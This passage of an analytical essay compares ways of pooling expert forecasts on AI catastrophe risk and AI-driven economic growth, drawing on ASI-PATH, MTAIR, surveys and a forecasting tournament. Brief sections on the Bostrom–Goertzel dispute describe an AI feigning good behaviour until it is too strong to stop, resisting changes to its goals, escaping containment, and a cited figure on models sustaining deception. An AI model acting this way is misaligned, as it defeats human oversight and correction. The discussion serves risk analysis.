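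- P1: such an AI is possible.
- P2: someone creates an early version, and it repeatedly improves itself.
- P3: attempts to contain it fail.

The other branch covers why the AI then does something catastrophic:

- P4: people fail to give it safe goals.
- P5: it doesn't arrive at safe goals by itself.
- P6: nothing else, such as another AI, deters it.

A catastrophe requires all six, so its probability is their product. Baum and colleagues set P1, P2 and P6 to 1 for convenience, because the dispute doesn't concern them. P2 involves the most economics, since it depends partly on whether anyone finds such a system worth building.

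Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about the other three. On P3, Bostrom warns that an AI could behave well until it is too strong to stop. Goertzel replies that lying consistently is hard, so an AI with bad values would probably reveal them while people could still correct it. On P4, Bostrom argues that human values are complicated and that a system with a simple goal would be easier to build. Goertzel thinks human values are harder to learn than most things, but not extraordinarily hard for systems that keep getting better at learning. On P5, Bostrom expects an AI to protect its goals from change, because a future self with other goals wouldn't achieve the present ones. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, though he accepts that people might find some results of those values abhorrent.

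| Factor | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3. Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| P4. People fail to give it safe goals | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| P5. It doesn't find safe goals itself | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.10 | – | – | 0.25 |

Baum and colleagues chose every number in this table. They inferred the probabilities from the two men's published arguments and set the weights by how convincing they found each argument. They describe the figures as illustrations made with little effort and say some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They also think 25% is probably too high, mainly because P2 should be well below 1.

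### What the weights do

The weights in ASI-PATH are a softened form of routing. If Baum and colleagues had given each factor entirely to the expert they found more convincing, Goertzel would have supplied P3 and P4 and Bostrom P5, and the total would have been 19% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.95). Equal weights give 26%, almost the same as the 25% from the chosen weights, because the chosen weights favour Goertzel on two factors and Bostrom on one, and the effects happen to cancel out.

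Swapping the two men's weights on one factor at a time shows where the weighting matters. The total becomes 29% with the swap on P3, 35% on P4 and 15% on P5.

The weight on P3 is the most outdated. Baum and colleagues gave Bostrom's view a weight of only 0.1, partly because AI systems at the time could learn to recognise faces but were far from able to outwit people by lying. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, cites evidence that AI models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. Reversing the weight would still raise the total by only four percentage points, because Baum and colleagues assumed that this dispute changes P3 by just 0.1. They reasoned that detecting an AI's values is only one part of containing it. Choosing the right specialist for P3 would therefore make little difference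 to the total unless that assumption changed too.

The calculation also assumes that an expert who is right about one factor is no more likely to be right about another. Someone who thinks one of the two men is the better judge, but doesn't know which, should average their totals instead. With equal weights, that gives 31% rather than 26%, because Bostrom's figures are higher on all three factors. The same covariance effect appeared with Carlsmith's reviewers, and weights that differ by factor can't capture it.

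### How the weights change the advice on confinement

Baum and colleagues used the model to examine AI confinement, which means preventing an AI from exchanging information with the outside world without permission. Stronger confinement should lower P3 but may raise P4, because an AI with little human contact has less chance to learn what people value. Bostrom has favoured strong confinement, whereas Goertzel has argued that an open project would be safer. Baum and colleagues concluded that the best level of confinement depends on the balance between P3 and P4, but they did not estimate how either changes with confinement.

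Their figures still allow a rough calculation. If confinement affects only P3 and P4, it lowers the risk when it reduces P3 by a larger factor than it increases P4. Bostrom's P4 is 0.9 and can't exceed 1, so any confinement that cuts P3 by more than 10% lowers the risk. Goertzel's P4 is 0.4 and could rise to 2.5 times that, so confinement would have to cut P3 by 60% before we could be sure it didn't raise the risk. With the weighted P4 of 0.55, the required cut is 45%.

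So giving Bostrom more weight on P4 strengthens the case for strict confinement. The weight on P3 doesn't affect these thresholds, which are all worst cases. If developers could put a good record of human decisions and ethical thinking inside the closed environment, as Baum and colleagues suggest, P4 might hardly rise.

### The MTAIR model

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project began as a map of the debates about AI catastrophe. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a diagram showing the main hypotheses and how they depend on one another, and software that can take probability estimates.

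The project planned to obtain those probabilities by a method close to routing. According to *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post in the project's series, who counts as an expert depends on the question. AI safety researchers are probably the right people for disputes about definitions, and machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists for other questions. The post doesn't list economists, although one of its examples needs them. In that example, an expert's forecast of progress in computer hardware might depend on whether AI has already sped up economic growth. The team also wanted to ask several groups some of the same questions to see whether fields disagree, and to combine specialists with generalist forecasters. When the post was written, the team had tried its methods only on its own members.

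The interactive model that the project released in 2023 is much simpler. It uses Carlsmith's six premises and runs in Analytica, a program for building models with uncertain inputs. Users can enter their own probabilities or select the answers that Open Philanthropy's reviewers gave. A table of sliders controls three sets of weights:

- how much Carlsmith's chain counts compared with outside-view arguments, which judge AI risk by the record of similar claims, such as past predictions of extinction or of revolutionary technologies;
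- how much each person's answers count within the chain, including the user's own;
- how much each of two outside-view arguments counts.

Each reviewer has a single weight for the whole chain. Suppose a user trusts the philosopher David Thorstad on whether a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, but not on when advanced AI will arrive. The user can't express that with the sliders. They would have to pool the reviewers' answers elsewhere, with different weights for each premise, and enter the results as their own.

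The weight on outside-view arguments can matter as much as the weights on experts. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended giving these arguments the same weight as Carlsmith's chain, which is more than they get by default. For example, if the chain gave 9% and the outside view gave 1%, the weighted average would be 7% if the chain had three times the weight, and 5% if the weights were equal.

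The model can also show how much the reviewers disagree. For each premise, it fits a bell curve to the log-odds of the reviewers' answers. It then combines the six curves by Monte Carlo simulation. Without this spread, the reviewers' median gives a risk of 9.15%. This must be roughly the product of their median answers to each premise, because the median of their own totals is far lower. With the spread, about a tenth of the results are above 17% and a twentieth are above 27%. In another plot from the model, half of the results are below 1%.

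The 9.15% is not directly comparable with ASI-PATH's 25%, because the two models split the problem differently and fill in different parts of it. Jackson and colleagues point out that results from models with different structures are hard to compare even when the models cover the same scenario.

The model draws the six values independently, so a single result can combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of disempowerment. Real reviewers are more consistent across premises. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's answers multiply to 44% and 30%, so two of the nine people who answered every premise had totals above 27%, compared with one in twenty of the model's results. Nine people are too few to give a reliable share, but the model probably produces too few very pessimistic results.

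The independent draws better represent a routed estimate with one specialist per premise. The total would usually be low, because at least one of the six specialists would probably have strong doubts about their own premise. Occasionally, all six would be pessimists and the total would be very high.

### Why the median falls and the mean does not

With Carlsmith's original figures, the MTAIR model gives a risk of 5%. As the user widens the spread around each of his figures, the median result drops to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. To see why, suppose a risk is the product of two factors, and half the experts on each factor give a low figure and half a high one, always with an average of 50%.

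| Answers on each factor | Possible products | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Half say 30%, half say 70% | 9%, 21%, 21%, 49% | 21% | 25% |
| Half say 10%, half say 90% | 1%, 9%, 9%, 81% | 9% | 25% |

The product can't exceed the lower of the two answers, so one low answer keeps it low however high the other is. Most combinations therefore come out low, and a few high ones balance them. The mean stays at exactly 25% because independent opinions have no covariance.

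A 2022 argument for optimism about AI risk relies on the low median. It used a survey in which 42 people interested in AI risk answered a modified version of Carlsmith's premises. A calculation that ignored their disagreement gave a risk of nearly 19%. Picking one person's answer at random for each premise, and repeating this 5,000 times, gave risk estimates with a geometric mean of 1.6%, about half of them below 3%. The conclusion was that the risk is more likely than not under 3%.

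The method comes from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has detected alien civilisations when rough estimates suggest there should be many. In that case the spread does change the answer, because the question is how likely it is that there are no other civilisations to detect, and wide uncertainty can make that quite likely even if the average estimate is high.

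The question about AI is how likely one event is, and the answer is the mean. Imagine ten unlabelled bottles, nine of water and one of poison. The median bottle is harmless, but someone who drinks one at random has a 10% chance of being poisoned, and the decision whether to drink should depend on that 10%. Similarly, the expected loss from a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by the damage, so a view that implies a very high risk counts in proportion to its chance of being right.

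The median also depends on how someone sets up the chain. In Soares's version, several things must all go right for humanity to survive. More disagreement about those things lowers the median chance of survival, so the median risk goes up instead of down.

The argument is right that when many plausible answers imply a small risk and a few imply an enormous one, it is valuable to find out which are right. The survey pointed to the step in which an AI's power-seeking grows until humanity is disempowered. That premise also mattered most when the previous section re-routed the published answers. The 1.6% behaves like a logarithmic pool, so it is only as reliable as the evidence behind the smallest answers.

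### When experts say 15% and 80%

The mean is the right figure for a decision only if the weights reflect how likely each expert is to be right. The MTAIR team doubted that anyone could set such weights credibly. They noted that two experts on AI risk may answer the same question with 15% and 80%, while two meteorologists seldom disagree that much about the chance of rain. With equal weights, the average is 47.5%, which neither expert believes. With meteorologists, one could at least check whose past forecasts were more accurate.

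The two experts may be answering different questions. The project's post on elicitation gives the example of "mesa-optimizers", roughly AI systems that develop goals of their own during training. Researchers disagree about what the term covers, so their probabilities that mesa-optimizers will emerge refer to different claims, and an average of them doesn't answer any one question. The team therefore planned to ask experts to sort cards with technical terms into groups and explain their choices before anyone gave a probability.

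Lohn objects to asking for a single probability because it mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side is certain to have a star, so Belief, the degree to which the evidence supports a star, is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who went only by the sides they had seen would estimate the probability as 1/3.

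An expert on AI risk could likewise give three numbers that add up to 1: how certain they are of a catastrophe, how certain they are that there won't be one, and how much they don't know. Lohn applies this to two groups that, in an earlier study, put the probability of AI-caused extinction at 0.1% and 25%. Both could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics were about 50% certain that it wouldn't happen and the worried group was only 0.15% certain. They would then disagree about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much is unknown, and averaging their probabilities would not show this disagreement.

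Lohn describes several rules for combining experts, two of which, Dempster's rule and Yager's rule, start by multiplying the experts' certainties. If the experts who say 15% and 80% admit no ignorance, their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, and their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. The remaining 0.71 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. The table applies these rules and the two ordinary pools to that pair, and to two experts who both say 45%.

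| Rule | 15% and 80% | 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 47.5% | 45% |
| Logarithmic pool | 46% | 45% |
| Dempster's rule | 41% | 40% |
| Yager's rule (Belief to Plausibility) | 12% to 83% | 20% to 70% |

Yager's range shows a decision-maker that the evidence conflicts, which the single numbers don't. But it is also wide for two people who agree completely, because the rule counts a shared 45% as partial conflict. The rule works better if experts assign their doubts to ignorance from the start. In Lohn's own example, two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe have a combined Belief of 32% if they assign the rest to ignorance, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule, if they assign it to certainty that nothing will happen. He calls the variety of rules and results an important shortcoming. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. For people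 who have read the same articles, he suggests a version of the logarithmic pool.

Keeping a range makes it harder to decide whether to act. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the risk of a $10 billion loss. It is worth the money if the risk is above 20%. The measure is therefore worth buying at an estimate of 47.5%, but a range of 12% to 83% leaves the decision open because it includes values on both sides of 20%. The decision-maker has to act on the low end, the high end or some point in between, and choosing a point in between amounts to weighting the experts.

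Multiplying estimates along a chain makes this worse. If three independent panels each reported a range of 12% to 83%, the product would run from 0.2% to 57%. Monte Carlo simulation couldn't narrow that result, because the panels' ranges don't show how likely each value within them is.

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers could help match experts to questions. Under either Dempster's or Yager's rule, a machine-learning researcher who claimed complete ignorance about how fast firms adopt new technology would leave an economist's answer to that question unchanged, and the researcher's answer about alignment could still count fully. The weights would then differ by factor without an organiser setting them. But they would depend on how well people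 judge the limits of their own knowledge, and in workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran, self-ratings were a poor guide to accuracy.

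## Economists and AI experts on AI progress and economic growth

A forecast of AI's economic effects depends on how capable AI will become, which is a machine-learning question, and on how those capabilities will affect output and jobs, which is an economic one. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked these questions separately, surveying 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. No other published study comes as close to splitting an AI forecast into machine-learning and economic factors. But every group answered both questions, so neither was reserved for the relevant specialists, and the survey covered growth, employment and inequality, not catastrophe.

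### Who answered, and what they had to imagine

Karger and colleagues recruited 27 of the AI experts from the research and engineering staff of AI companies. The other 25 were AI policy researchers at American think tanks, so only about half of the AI experts would belong on a machine-learning panel. Of the economists, 24 worked on the economics of AI, 43 worked on growth and technological change, and just two came from a separate list of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about one in forty of the invited experts ended up in the final sample.

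Everyone read descriptions of three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030:

- Slow progress: AI is a useful assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely solves hard scientific problems.
- Moderate progress: AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs of up to five days, run business projects that last several days, and drive a taxi anywhere a person can.
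- Rapid progress: AI outperforms every freelance programmer, compresses years of research into months or days, and manages companies as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can do the chores in any home.

A capability counts only if an AI system has it as reliably as a human professional and at no greater cost. The descriptions leave out adoption, and Karger and colleagues reminded people that regulation, social norms or slow integration could stop firms from using what the systems can do. This is a sensible place to divide the question, because economists can then judge adoption knowing the systems' cost and error rate.

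The dates fit together less well. People forecast average annual growth for 2025–2029 and for 2045–2049. The earlier period ends a year before the date the scenarios describe, so it would miss much of the effect of rapid progress. The later period begins fourteen years after that date, and the scenarios don't specify how far AI gets in between. Anyone forecasting growth in the late 2040s therefore had to forecast AI progress after 2030 themselves, even when they were told which scenario to assume.

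For the machine-learning half, people estimated, for each scenario, the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would choose it most often as the best match. The question included predictions that 361 experts made in June 2025 about how such a panel would divide, which averaged 30% for slow, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. Seeing those figures may have made the groups' answers more similar.

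### Routing the growth forecast

The table shows each group's average probability for the three scenarios and its median forecast of annual growth in each. The last row shows the growth each group forecast without assuming a scenario.

| Scenario | Probability: economists | Probability: AI experts | Growth 2025–29: economists | Growth 2025–29: AI experts | Growth 2045–49: economists | Growth 2045–49: AI experts |
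|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 38.1% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 45.9% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 16.1% | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| No scenario assumed | – | – | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

Multiplying each growth figure by the probability of its scenario and adding the results rebuilds the economists' forecast for 2025–2029:

(0.386 × 2.0) + (0.474 × 2.6) + (0.140 × 3.3) = 2.47

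This is almost exactly the 2.5% they gave directly. The study's checks probably helped, since Karger and colleagues contacted people whose scenario forecasts didn't fit their overall forecast and let them revise.

Routing would take the scenario probabilities from the AI experts and the growth figures from the economists. The next table gives the result beside the other three combinations. (The AI experts' probabilities add up to 100.1% because of rounding, so the calculation scales them down slightly.)

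| Probabilities from | Growth figures from | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | Economists | 2.47% | 2.59% |
| AI experts | Economists | 2.48% | 2.61% |
| Economists | AI experts | 2.83% | 3.64% |
| AI experts | AI experts | 2.85% | 3.68% |

Using the AI experts' probabilities for AI progress instead of the economists' changes the forecast by about 0.02 percentage points in either period, because the two groups give similar probabilities. Even a machine-learning panel with very different views could not change the forecast much, because with the economists' growth figures for the late 2040s it must lie between 2.0%, if slow progress is certain, and 3.5%, if rapid progress is certain.

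The source of the growth figures matters far more than the source of the probabilities. Replacing only the economists' 3.5% for the rapid scenario with the AI experts' 5.3% raises the routed 2.61% to 2.90%, about fifteen times the effect of swapping the probabilities. Replacing the economists' 2.8% for the moderate scenario with the AI experts' 4.0% would add even more, 0.55 percentage points, because people think that scenario is nearly three times as likely as the rapid one. Using all three of the AI experts' figures gives growth of 3.68%, at which the economy doubles every 19 years instead of every 27.

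These sums are approximations because they combine average probabilities with median growth figures. Medians don't add up as averages do, and even averages would miss any covariance between the probabilities and the growth figures. The economists' rebuilt forecasts are close to their direct ones, but the AI experts' rebuilt forecasts are 2.85% and 3.68%, compared with the 2.5% and 3.0% they gave directly. The tables can therefore show that swapping the probabilities makes little difference, but they are a poor guide to the AI experts' actual forecast.

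### Who should forecast growth under rapid progress

Adoption doesn't seem to explain the gap between the economists' growth forecast of 3.5% and the AI experts' 5.3%. When the survey asked what share of working hours people will spend with help from generative AI in 2050, after rapid progress, the median economist said 62% and the median AI expert 60%. The two groups appear to disagree about how much more the economy will produce as a result. The superforecasters said 33%, yet their growth forecast of 4.0% was higher than the economists'.

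In their written reasons, the economists mentioned that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected energy and chip shortages, an ageing population and trade wars to slow growth. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey with several universities and the Chicago Fed. Its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, adds that some economists doubted whether a rich country could sustain growth of 10% or more, which none has done before.

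These precedents may not apply. Factory owners needed decades to rearrange their buildings and workforce around electric motors, but in the rapid scenario AI could plan and carry out much of the reorganisation itself. Karger and colleagues note that the survey page prominently displayed historical data, which may also have kept the economists' forecasts close to past trends.

The AI experts don't offer a clear alternative. The middle half of their growth forecasts for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress runs from 3.1% to 10.0%, compared with 3.0% to 4.5% for the economists. If an organiser asked three or four AI experts, the answer would depend heavily on which ones replied. A panel of economists would give a more stable answer, though not necessarily a more accurate one.

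### What the study's weights correct

Karger and colleagues weight the economists' answers only to make the sample resemble the group they invited. The economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the weights make experienced and North American economists count for more. The weights don't measure expertise. If too few junior economists had replied, the same method would have given them more weight. The other groups' answers are unweighted.

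The correction lowers the economists' growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%, presumably because the underrepresented economists expect less growth. That reduces the rebuilt total by 0.07 points, more than three times the effect of using the AI experts' probabilities.

The survey collected data that could be used to weight respondents by performance. It asked five multiple-choice questions about the current state of AI, including one about the length of software task that AI could complete more than half the time. It also asked for forecasts of American unemployment and inflation in March 2026 and of growth during 2026. An organiser could use the multiple-choice answers to weight people's scenario probabilities and the short-term forecasts to weight their growth figures, so each person would have a separate weight for each half of the estimate. Karger and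 colleagues did neither, and short-term accuracy may be a poor guide to accuracy about 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute expects to learn over time which group's predictions were most accurate. Until then, the best evidence on each group's accuracy comes from older forecasts, including those in the next section.

### Splitting up the disagreement

The recalculation compares groups, but people also disagree within each group. Karger and colleagues asked whether that disagreement is mostly about how fast AI will progress or about what progress will do to the economy. They measured it by variance, the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean, because they could split the total variance into parts that add up to it. Their method has four steps.

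1. Each person gave a low, middle and high forecast of growth, once without assuming any scenario and once for rapid progress. Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each set of three numbers.
2. From the two curves and the person's probability of rapid progress, they worked out what that person must expect if progress is slow or moderate. They left out people whose answers allowed no consistent result.
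3. They pooled all the curves into one distribution. This is like drawing a scenario at random, then a forecaster, with those who think the scenario likelier having a better chance, and then a growth rate from that forecaster's curve.
4. They split the variance of the pooled distribution into four parts.

They illustrate this with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% probability and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% probability and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Each is also somewhat unsure about growth within each scenario. The table shows the four parts for this pair and for the real economists' forecasts for 2025–2029.

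| Source of variance | A and B | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between people about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Each person's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between people about how likely the scenarios are | 11% | 0.3% |

Unlike A and B, who disagree mainly about AI itself, the economists disagree mainly about its effects. Disagreement about those effects accounts for 16.1% of the variance, compared with 0.3% for disagreement about AI progress. Both are small compared with a typical economist's own uncertainty, which is larger than the gap between one economist's best guess and another's.

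The same pattern holds for the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050. Disagreement about effects makes up 40% of the variance among economists and 62% among AI experts, while disagreement about AI progress makes up less than 1% in both groups.

The 0.3% does not mean that economists agree about AI. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario anything from 17% to 60%. The figure is small because of how the last part in the table works:

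disagreement about AI progress = (average growth if rapid − average growth otherwise)² × variance of people's probabilities of rapid progress

For A and B, average growth is 7.6% if progress is rapid and 2.24% otherwise, with each average weighted toward the one who thinks that scenario likelier. The squared gap between these averages is 28.7, and the variance of A's and B's probabilities of rapid progress, 40% and 10%, is 0.0225. Their product is 0.65, or 11% of the total variance of 6.05. For the real economists, the published figures imply a gap of only about one percentage point. If they had expected rapid progress to add five points instead of one, the same disagreement about its probability would have contributed 25 times as much variance. So the 0.3% partly reflects the economists' shared view that growth won't differ much between the scenarios.

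Treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario also makes the method count some disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about its effects. An economist who thinks moderate progress is likely will expect more growth in the combined scenario than one who thinks slow progress is likely. The amount miscounted is probably small, because the economists' median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 percentage points. Even their wide disagreement about which is more likely would account for only about 2% of the total variance. Counting that 2% as disagreement about AI progress would still leave disagreement about effects much larger.

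### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

Tom Cunningham, who works on the economics of AI, had reached the opposite conclusion in a 2025 post on growth forecasts. Karger and colleagues quote him as writing, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ mainly on what AI systems will be able to do, and much less on how quickly firms will adopt them or how well AI can replace human work.

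The most extreme published forecasts fit his account. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, in the online magazine AI Frontiers, contrasts Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who projects that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, whose scenarios include growth of up to 18% a year. It traces the difference to three questions, starting with which jobs AI can automate. Karger and colleagues accept that sceptics like Acemoglu and optimists like Korinek use much of the same theory but make very different assumptions about AI.

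Both claims could be true, each of a different group. Cunningham's claim covers forecasters who expect anything from almost no effect to an economic explosion. The survey included few people who expect an explosion, and Karger and colleagues say that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme views in the AI industry. If more people in the sample had expected growth of 18% after rapid progress, the gap in the formula would have been wider, and disagreement about the probability of rapid progress would have mattered more.

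Karger and colleagues also point out that people may read the same scenario differently. Each description covers both office work and robots, so two people who assume rapid progress may picture different systems. One may imagine AI that only just reaches the rapid level, and the other AI that goes far beyond it. Some of what the method counts as disagreement about economics would then be disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect is limited, because most people who departed from the descriptions in their written reasons did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

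That answer is more convincing for the forecasts to 2029 than for those to 2049. An economist and an AI engineer can agree on what AI does in 2030 and still expect very different systems in 2045, and the method would count all of that difference as disagreement about economics. The gap between the economists' 3.5% and the AI experts' 5.3% may partly reflect different expectations about AI after 2030. But the forecasts to 2029 end before the scenarios are due to arrive. This narrows the gap between forecasts for rapid progress and for the other scenarios, so less of the variance comes from disagreement about AI. The decomposition is good evidence about the economists in this survey but a weak test of Cunningham's claim.

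Economists may also not fully accept the premise. In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. Now that he has, he expects that things would "go bananas". If it took a specialist that long, some of the survey's economists may well have had something milder in mind when they answered questions about the rapid scenario. An organiser could ask economists to write down which capabilities they are assuming, and have a machine-learning specialist check the list before they give a number.

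### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. In February 2026, it put a shorter version of the questions to 54 economists, 126 AI experts from industry and policy, 51 computer scientists, 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public. Karger and colleagues compare the answers to the two versions. The table shows the medians for rapid progress.

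| Group | Probability: main survey | Probability: LEAP | Growth 2045–49 if rapid: main survey | Growth 2045–49 if rapid: LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists | – | 15% | – | 5.5% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| General public | 19% | 20% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

The median economist in LEAP gave rapid progress twice the probability that the median economist in the main survey did. Karger and colleagues can't tell whether this is because the samples differ or because people changed their minds as AI advanced over the winter. Combining the LEAP economists' median probabilities, scaled to add up to 100%, with the main survey's growth figures raises forecast growth for 2025–2029 only from 2.5% to 2.6%.

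LEAP has a separate group of computer scientists, which makes it better suited to routing than the main survey. Their answers show that the choice of machine-learning panel also matters. They thought rapid progress less likely than the AI experts did (15% against 23%), and even less likely than the economists did. But they expected rapid progress to have larger effects than the economists did, with growth of 5.0% in 2025–2029 rather than 3.0%. An organiser could reasonably ask either the computer scientists or the AI experts, who work at AI companies and policy institutes, how likely rapid progress is.

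Later waves covered a wider range of questions. In one, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the panel gave dates by which rapid progress would arrive, rather than its probability by 2030. In June and July 2026, the panel answered questions about advanced economies as a whole. According to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected these economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The panel's experts had given the same 5% for the United States in February. The median expert also saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%.

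### From growth to catastrophe

The wave before that included a question on how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Many questions in that wave specified which AI progress scenario to assume. When a question about catastrophe specifies a scenario, an organiser can route the risk estimate in the same way as the growth forecast above.

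The machine-learning half of the question, the probability of rapid progress, would matter much more for risk than it does for growth. The economists expect growth of 2% even if progress is slow, so a higher probability of rapid progress raises their forecast only a little. The risk of catastrophe, however, may be close to zero unless progress is rapid. If only rapid progress can lead to a catastrophe, and does so with a probability of 5%, then the 10% probability of rapid progress given by the main survey's median economist would imply a risk of 0.5%, and the 20% given by the median economist in LEAP would imply 1%. Moving from 10% to 20% would therefore double the risk, while it added a tenth of a percentage point to growth. The middle half of the economists in the main survey gave probabilities from about 7% to 20%, which would make a threefold difference to any risk that depends on rapid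 progress in this way. This is still much less than the factor of 57 between the two groups' answers to Carlsmith's last three premises.

Growth forecasts are also a poor substitute for the deployment factor in this kind of chain. Some of the economists allowed for social unrest or existential risk when they considered rapid progress. Karger and colleagues quote one who thought that humanity might lose control of AI or of global stability, which could reduce growth to zero. A low growth forecast can therefore mean either that firms will make little use of AI or that they will use it and disaster will follow, and these have opposite implications for risk. The question about working hours comes closer to measuring deployment. The economists expected generative AI to assist people during 8% of working hours in 2030 if progress is slow, 13% if moderate and 24% if rapid. But that question covers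 AI that assists workers, while the danger in Carlsmith's argument comes from systems that make and carry out their own plans.

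## Specialists and generalist forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Routing assumes that specialists answer questions about their field better than other people do. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is the largest test of that assumption on catastrophic risks. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, biological risk, nuclear war, climate change or threats to humanity in general. The AI specialists gave much higher estimates of AI risk than the superforecasters did, and enough of the shorter-term questions now have answers to check which group was more accurate on those.

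### The tournament and its estimates

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, described its four stages in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. People first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams, and in the last stage each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants gave reasons as well as numbers and could win cash prizes for arguments that their teammates found useful. Everyone answered the questions about existential risks, whatever their field. But the organisers recorded each person's field, which lets us see what would have happened if they had sent each question to specialists in its field.

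The table shows the median forecasts of AI risk that Rose Hadshar and the institute published. A catastrophe means AI causes more than 10% of humanity to die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
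| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

For 2100, the specialists' estimates are about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. For 2030, the ratios are 35 and 200. The two groups therefore disagree partly about how soon the danger will come.

The specialists also disagreed among themselves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. An organiser who recruits three or four AI specialists could easily get an answer below the superforecasters' median or far above it.

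Specialists in nuclear war also put the risk of extinction from their own subject higher than the superforecasters did, at 0.5% by 2100 compared with 0.07%. For asteroids and other natural causes, where anyone can work out a rate from a long record, both groups said about 0.004%. Karger takes this agreement to mean that experts don't simply exaggerate every small risk.

Knowledge of AI can't fully explain the gap on AI. People who gave high estimates for one kind of risk tended to give high estimates for the others, so the specialists in pandemics or nuclear war were probably more worried about AI than the superforecasters were. The experts as a whole, fewer than half of whom specialised in AI, put the risk of extinction from any cause at 6%, against the superforecasters' 1%. The organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, who had no specialist knowledge. They put the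 risk of extinction from AI at 2%, which is closer to the AI specialists' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

### Where in the chain the two groups disagree

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely extinction from any cause would be if certain things had happened by 2070. One was AGI, which they defined as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, or a comparably large transformation. The other was a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%. The first row of the table gives the earlier forecasts of AI-caused extinction from only the people who answered this survey, so its figures differ a little from those above.

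| Extinction by 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, no condition | 2% | 0.225% |
| If AGI exists by 2070 | 6% | 1% |
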